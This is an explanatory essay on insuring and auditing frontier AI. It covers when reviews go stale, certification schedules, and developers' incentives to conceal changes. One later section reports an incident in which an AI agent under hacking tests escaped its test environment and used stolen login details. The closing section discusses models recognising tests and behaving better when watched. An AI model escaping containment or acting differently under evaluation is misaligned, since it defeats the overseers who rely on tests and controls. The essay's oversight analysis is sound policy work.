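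The plan's weakness is its reliance on the 1 in 1,000 estimate. Another jury might put the chance at 1 in 10,000 and award $100 million, and no later event would show which jury was right. Developers would also have a strong reason to hide near misses, so the plan needs compulsory incident reports. If insurance covered the punitive damages, the insurer would want to check the developer's containment. But Trout and colleagues note a disagreement over such damages, because limiting or barring them would make developers easier to insure.

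Under Weil's plan, insurers would have to disclose their assessments of the largest risks and would be liable for false ones. He compares this with the prices and policy wording that insurers already file with state regulators.

For example, an insurer that earns $20 million a year from a developer might report a 1 in 100,000 chance of catastrophe when its own staff had written 1 in 1,000. A regulator could discover this by reading the insurer's files, without waiting for an accident. If the regulator examined one assessment in five and caught every lie in those it examined, a fine of more than $100 million would make lying unprofitable.

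It is much easier for a regulator to prove that an insurer misreported its estimate than to prove that an honest estimate was wrong. The insurer might therefore avoid asking its staff for an estimate. To prevent this, the law would have to name the dangers that insurers must investigate and require them to record their estimates and evidence.

### When nobody can pay

A bigger fund would not help if a disaster left nobody to collect from it. Trout and colleagues accept that no institution can insure against human extinction, but hope that insuring smaller, related disasters would help prevent it. Weil adds that some catastrophes could stop the courts from working, so even unlimited liability would not deter developers enough. Near-miss damages and fines for false assessments avoid this problem because they are due before a catastrophe, but they depend on someone noticing the danger in time.

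Insurance helps least with dangers that cause no smaller losses before a disaster, such as a model that can help someone make a biological weapon. The insurer would have no earlier claims to learn from, and Weil himself wants targeted public oversight of the risks that premiums don't reflect.

A public regulator would have to decide how much risk of these disasters is acceptable and which test results should stop a release. It would need a legal right to see unreleased models and internal records, and the power to halt training or use without first proving that harm had occurred. Private evaluators could still run many of the tests. Officials do not bear the losses from their mistakes either, so someone outside the agency would need to check its work. If insurers dealt with more ordinary failures, the government could assign its few experts to biological weapons and loss of control.

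## How can a review stay valid when the model changes?

A reviewer's finding describes a system as it was during the test. If an evaluator finds in March that a model can't help anyone make a pathogen, that may no longer be true in June, because the developer may have trained the model further or a user may have found a better way to question it. Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks.

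### What can change after a review?

The examples in the table are invented.

| What changes | Example | Does the model usually get a new version number? |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | The developer trains the model on more chemistry | Yes |
| System instructions, the standing text a model receives before each conversation | The developer tells the model to trust anyone who claims to be a researcher | No |
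| Tools | The model can now run code and send emails | No |
| Safeguards | Staff loosen a filter after customers complain | No |
| Users | Criminals discover the model | No |
| Scale of use | Ten times as many people use the model | No |
| Knowledge of how to draw out an ability | Someone publishes a new way to get past refusals | No |

A customer who only compares version numbers would miss most of these changes. The developer might miss some too, since it doesn't control who its users are or what they discover.

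Wider use can increase the risk even if the model behaves exactly as it did in the test. Suppose a model gives dangerous help once in 10 million conversations. At 1 million conversations a day, this happens about once every ten days, and at 100 million, about ten times a day. The reviewer's measurement would still be accurate, but a conclusion that the risk was acceptable might no longer hold.

Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025), in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, expect findings about a model's behaviour to go out of date fastest, because people keep finding new ways to attack it. They expect findings about logging and access controls to last longer, and findings about who can stop a release to last longest. This ranking is their judgement, not a measurement, but it seems right, and it suggests that reviewers shouldn't re-examine everything equally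 often.

### How quickly does a finding go out of date?

Suppose a developer makes six changes a year, and each has a 10% chance of making a finding false. On average, 0.6 such changes arrive each year, so

chance that the finding still holds = exp(−0.6 × years since the review).

In this invented example, the chance is exp(−0.6), about 55%, after a year and exp(−0.15), about 86%, after three months.

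The calculation assumes that the finding was initially correct, that changes arrive at random but at a steady average rate, and that each change is equally likely to make the finding false, regardless of the others. It also assumes that no later change makes a false finding true again. If the developer made exactly six changes in the year, the chance that the finding still held would be 0.9 to the sixth power, or 53%.

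Nobody has measured the 10%, and the answer depends heavily on it. If each change had a 2% chance of making the finding false, the finding would have an 89% chance of still being true at the end of the year. At 20%, that chance would be only 30%. The changes probably aren't independent either. A new tool may be harmless until the developer also loosens the filter that limited its use.

In the example, the finding would hold on an average of 75% of days with a new review every year, and 93% with one every three months. But four basic audits a year would cost $1.2 million to $2.4 million at the prices Brundage and colleagues guess.

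### Version numbers and expiry dates

The simplest response is to certify only one version of a system. This is honest and cheap for the reviewer, but the certificate may not last long. Gomez and colleagues cite an estimate that major frontier models come out roughly every 110 days. A developer that kept to that pace would replace its model about three times a year.

A rule that voids the certificate after any change to a system can also make that system less safe. A developer that finds a hole in its filter should close it the same day, but the rule gives the developer a reason to leave it open until the next review.

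An expiry date avoids this problem and is easy to understand. However, the developer has to pay for another review even if nothing has changed, and the certificate stays valid until that date even if the developer removes the main safeguard the day after the test.

Brundage and colleagues prefer what they call live certification. The certificate would list the conditions it depends on, such as the model version, the safety settings and how customers access the model. If one of these changed materially, the certificate would lapse or drop to a lower level until a reviewer had reviewed the system again. They point to aviation, where an organisation must apply to amend its approval if it changes so much that it no longer meets the requirements. A similar rule for AI would be harder to write because there is no agreement yet on how large a change in a model's abilities should count as material.

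### Retesting on a schedule

Shipping has long used scheduled checks. Owners usually have their ships certified by a classification society, a private body such as Lloyd's Register that sets standards for hulls and machinery. Surveyors typically inspect a ship every year, more closely about halfway through a five-year cycle, and most thoroughly at the end of it, with the ship out of the water for part of the work. Owners must also report serious damage and major alterations between surveys. If an owner misses a survey, the society can suspend the ship's certificate, and the owner could then lose its insurance too, because insurers commonly require the certificate.

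Ship classification is a useful model because it combines quick regular checks with occasional thorough ones, and adds a duty to report anything important in between. But the shipowner chooses and pays the classification society, so scheduled surveys don't remove the conflict of interest that also affects AI auditors. Scheduled surveys also suit ships better than AI models, because hulls rust slowly and in places where surveyors know to look, while a developer can give a model a new tool in an afternoon.

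AIUC's scheme for AI agents has a similar schedule, with an annual audit as well as the quarterly tests. Fin's *AIUC-1 Certification* says AIUC also updates the standard itself each quarter. This is valuable because last year's tests may not include the attacks people use now. But *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification* notes that the certificate reflects only the annual audit, and advises customers to ask for evidence from the most recent quarterly test.

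Many of these agents run on another company's model. If that company updates the model the day after a test, almost three months could pass before AIUC tests the agent again. The company selling the agent also knows roughly when the next test is due and could postpone a risky change until afterwards. In Gujarat, the researchers avoided this problem by not telling auditors when repeat visits would happen. AI reviewers could similarly test the public product without telling the developer when.

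### Reviewing again after a major change

Weil would have insurers cover the AI developer, not each model, and adjust the premium as the developer's activities change. Businesses usually buy liability insurance a year at a time, and it covers their operations as a whole. Insurers therefore don't need to write policies lasting several years, he argues, which a critic might say is impossible for a technology that changes every few months.

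He compares this with workers' compensation. The insurer sets the premium from the employer's estimate of its payroll, then corrects it at the end of the year using the actual payroll. An AI insurer could do the same with computing power or the number of users. Correcting a premium for a model's danger would be much harder, since that doesn't appear in any company's accounts.

Under Weil's plan, three kinds of change would lead to re-underwriting, a fresh look at the risk before the policy ends:

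- The developer begins a new frontier training run.
- It publishes the weights of a model that customers could previously reach only through the developer's own service.
- A model shows abilities beyond those that the insurer's evaluators originally tested.

The insurer would handle smaller updates through its usual monitoring, which could save a lot of work. In the earlier example, suppose two of the six changes each year are major and each has a 25% chance of making the finding false, while the other four have a 2.5% chance each. If reviewers re-examined the model before each major change took effect, the finding would hold on about 95% of days. That is slightly better than with four scheduled reviews a year, and it takes half as many reviews.

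The result depends on the developer reporting its major changes. If it reported only half of them, the finding would hold on about 74% of days, slightly fewer than with one scheduled review a year.

The first two triggers are easy to define, and an insurer could check them against records of computing use and published files. For open weights, the insurer should finish its review before publication, because the developer can't recall downloaded copies. The third trigger is partly circular, since someone has to retest the model to learn that its abilities have grown. A plan based on triggers therefore still needs some scheduled tests.

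### Approving changes in advance

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) lets makers of AI medical devices agree some changes with it in advance. Its guidance, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024), describes a three-part plan in which the manufacturer lists the changes it intends to make, explains how it will develop and test them, and assesses their benefits and risks. If the FDA authorises the plan with the device, the manufacturer can make the listed changes without applying again. The FDA's August 2025 update to the guidance recommends the same three parts.

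Suppose a company makes software that looks for tumours in chest scans, and wants to retrain it for two more brands of scanner. Its plan might require the new version to find at least 94% of the tumours in a set of scans that weren't used to develop it. The company can release the new version under the plan only if it passes this test, and would then update the instructions and record what it did. The company can't use the plan to make the software diagnose pneumonia, because the FDA never considered that change.

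The FDA recommends that the plan include only a few changes, each specific enough to test. A manufacturer that wants to alter the plan will generally need a new review. If the manufacturer departs from the plan, the device would generally become illegal to sell, and the FDA can ask a court to stop sales or seize the product. An AI auditor has no comparable power, so a developer could break an agreement with an auditor and lose only the certificate.

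The FDA also guards against a series of small changes adding up to a large one. Many new devices reach the US market because their makers show that they are substantially equivalent to an existing device. If the existing device has a change plan, the maker must compare the new device with the version from before any changes under that plan. AI reviewers could likewise compare each update with the last version they examined, not just with the previous update. Ten updates that each make a model 2% more likely to give forbidden help may look minor individually, but together they make it 22% more likely.

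For frontier AI, advance approval would suit changes such as a stricter filter or a cheaper version of the same model. The developer could agree to repeat certain tests and to withhold the update if the results were worse than a set limit. Advance approval wouldn't make sense for the next frontier model, because nobody can list that model's abilities before it exists.

Most of the work comes at the start, when the developer writes the tests and the reviewer decides whether they are good enough. If they settle on bad tests, the mistake can last, because the reviewer won't normally examine each update. The FDA, for example, does not intend to review changes again if the manufacturer made them properly under its plan.

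### Watching the system all the time

Scheduled and triggered reviews both leave gaps that continuous monitoring could fill. A law firm's article on Mondaq suggests that insurers could track an AI system's error rate, how often people overrule it, whether its behaviour is drifting, and what updates its owner makes. After an accident, the monitoring records could also show which version was running and who approved the last change.

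The firm expects that insurers may treat monitoring as they treat multi-factor authentication in cyber insurance. A client without monitoring might have to accept lower limits, pay more of each loss itself or go without cover. The firm also argues that insurers will have to judge how good the monitoring is. This is sensible, but it requires expertise that Schwarcz and Wolff say insurers are reluctant to pay for.

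Monitoring detects changes in everyday behaviour well. If a developer switches off a filter, the share of refused requests will probably fall within hours. Monitoring is much worse at detecting an ability that nobody has used yet. Millions of harmless conversations provide little evidence about whether the model could help a skilled biologist who asked the right questions.

Someone also has to pay for continuous monitoring and protect the data. Outsiders must either receive a steady supply of customers' conversations or confidential records, or trust the developer to summarise them. This is one reason the two highest AI Assurance Levels would cost so much. The second level includes a simpler check that customers are using the system the auditors tested, which is a cheap way to catch some of the worst mismatches.

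### How four plans handle change

The European Union's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) combines several of these responses. Developers that sign it agree to monitor a model after release and to run quick tests throughout its life, at points they choose and justify. These points could depend on time, computing power, who has access or what tools the model can use. Developers must also carry out a full risk assessment before putting the model on the market and again after certain later changes, but they needn't repeat parts that are still appropriate.

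The developer must also check, at least every 12 months after release, whether its safety framework is adequate and whether it has followed the framework. It must do this sooner if it has reason to think the framework no longer works, for instance because a safeguard has weakened. A near miss involving a similar model at another company can also be a reason. The developer then has five business days to give the EU's AI Office an unredacted copy of any updated framework.

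| Plan | What leads to another look? | Who looks? | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weil's insurance plan | A major change, or the yearly renewal | The insurer, or an evaluator it hires | The insurer may not hear about the change |
| AIUC-1 | The calendar, for quarterly tests and yearly audits | AIUC and an auditor the client chooses | The system can change between tests |
| The two highest AI Assurance Levels | Any material change, detected by continuous monitoring | Several outside auditors | Neither was fully workable in January 2026 |
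| EU code of practice | Points the developer chooses, serious incidents, and the 12-month check | Mostly the developer | The developer may choose convenient points |

I think the EU code has the best set of triggers, because it includes new models, incidents and safeguards that stop working. It also makes developers estimate when they will have a model more dangerous than their current ones, which could help outside evaluators plan their work. But a developer that checks itself may miss the same problems twice. The code would be stronger if the insurer or an outside auditor did some of the quick tests.

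### Who would report a change that raises the premium?

Suppose a developer has a $500 million insurance policy and a 1% chance each year of an accident that would use up the full amount. Ignoring the insurer's expenses, the annual premium is $5 million. The developer then gives its model a new tool that doubles the risk to 2%. If it tells the insurer, the premium rises to $10 million.

A developer that doesn't tell its insurer about a change to the model saves $5 million a year, but the insurer may refuse to pay after an accident. If there is a 2% chance each year of an accident that leads to a $500 million claim, and a 40% chance that the insurer can then prove the developer hid the change, the developer loses an average of $4 million a year in refused claims. That is $1 million less than it saves by saying nothing.

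For a smaller change, reporting costs less than hiding. If the new tool raised the risk only from 1% to 1.2%, reporting it would cost $1 million a year, while hiding it would cost an average of $2.4 million. So the developer has reason to report minor changes and hide the ones that matter most. A judgment-proof developer has even less reason to report changes.

A developer's interests don't always conflict with disclosure. Brundage and colleagues point out that a company also wants to know if an update has accidentally made its product worse. This gives the company a reason to monitor for such accidents, but not to report a profitable change it made on purpose.

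An auditor has some reason to notice changes, because a new review would earn it another fee, but it could lose the client by insisting on one. A business that builds on someone else's model may be unable to report a change even if it wants to. For example, an airline whose policy covers a chatbot running on one named model can't tell its insurer about an update that the developer never announced.

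Monitoring has drawbacks for honest developers too. The same law firm expects arguments over gaps in the logs, slow responses to alerts, and problems that were visible in the data before a loss. A developer might decide it is safer to log less. Companies may also have lost or overwritten the relevant records by the time they learn of an incident, so the EU code has developers keep track of this information before anything goes wrong.

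Reporting duties work better when someone else can discover the event. Hospitals and power companies will notice if an AI system disrupts them, so a developer that hides the cause takes a serious risk. Signatories of the EU code have two days to report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure and five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach, according to the law firm BCLP. A duty to report changes to the system instructions would work less well, because no one outside the developer sees a quiet change.

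Insurers could encourage developers to report changes promptly by promising those who do that their premiums won't rise until renewal. In the example, a developer that reported a change halfway through the year would pay nothing extra until the next policy, though the insurer would carry the extra risk for six months. Insurers could also require automatic records of changes to tools and filters, so that the developer doesn't have to decide whether to report each one. If an insurer proves concealment, the law could still make it pay the victims first and then recover the money from the developer, so that victims don't lose compensation because the developer hid a change.

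### Why a review at public release can be too late

A review timed for public release can't prevent harm that happens during earlier testing. In 2026, AI models reached outside systems while developers were still testing them. In the incident involving Hugging Face, an OpenAI agent that was supposed to be testing its own hacking skills got out of its test environment and onto the internet using stolen login details, according to another article on Mondaq.

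Testing can be riskier than ordinary use. To find out how well a model can hack, developers may weaken the safeguards that normally make it refuse and rely on the test environment to contain it. Weil says the Hugging Face breach revealed failures in both. A reviewer who examined only the finished product would see the safeguards restored and might never look at the test environment.

The first outside check should therefore come before the developer runs dangerous tests. The reviewer would need to ask whether the model can reach the internet, what passwords it could find, who is watching and who can stop it. Containment is easier to inspect than a model's intentions, and a security firm could do much of the work without access to the weights. The check would cause a delay when the developer most wants results, but checking a test environment once, and again after each major change, should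 take much less time than repeatedly evaluating the model.

Weil's plan could cover development before release because a new frontier training run leads to re-underwriting. But the insurer would have to finish its check before the risky tests began. Otherwise, it might adjust the premium only after an accident had happened. The EU code also covers development before release, and a developer could choose the start of hacking tests as one of the points for another assessment.

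### What if the model recognises the retest?

Repeated testing can mislead reviewers because a model may behave differently when it is tested. Suppose a model gave forbidden help in 5% of tests in January and 1% in April. Its developer may have made it safer, or the model may have become better at recognising tests. If the April model's training data had also included the test questions, the lower rate would be even weaker evidence that the model was safer.

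Brundage and colleagues want developers to promise not to keep the test questions or train on them without the auditor's consent. They also suggest hiding distinctive material among the questions. If a later model can reproduce that material, the auditor will know that the questions got into its training. But the method can't show whether the model has learned to recognise tests in general.

Reviewers could repeat some old questions, add new ones, and run both sets on the new model and a saved copy of the earlier one. This would be better than writing all new questions each time, because a change in the score might then reflect harder or easier questions. They could also compare the results with records of ordinary use, where the model is less likely to respond as though it is being tested. If the model refuses dangerous requests in the laboratory but accepts similar ones from customers,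 reviewers should trust the customer records. They have to rely on the test alone for requests so rare that no customer has made them.
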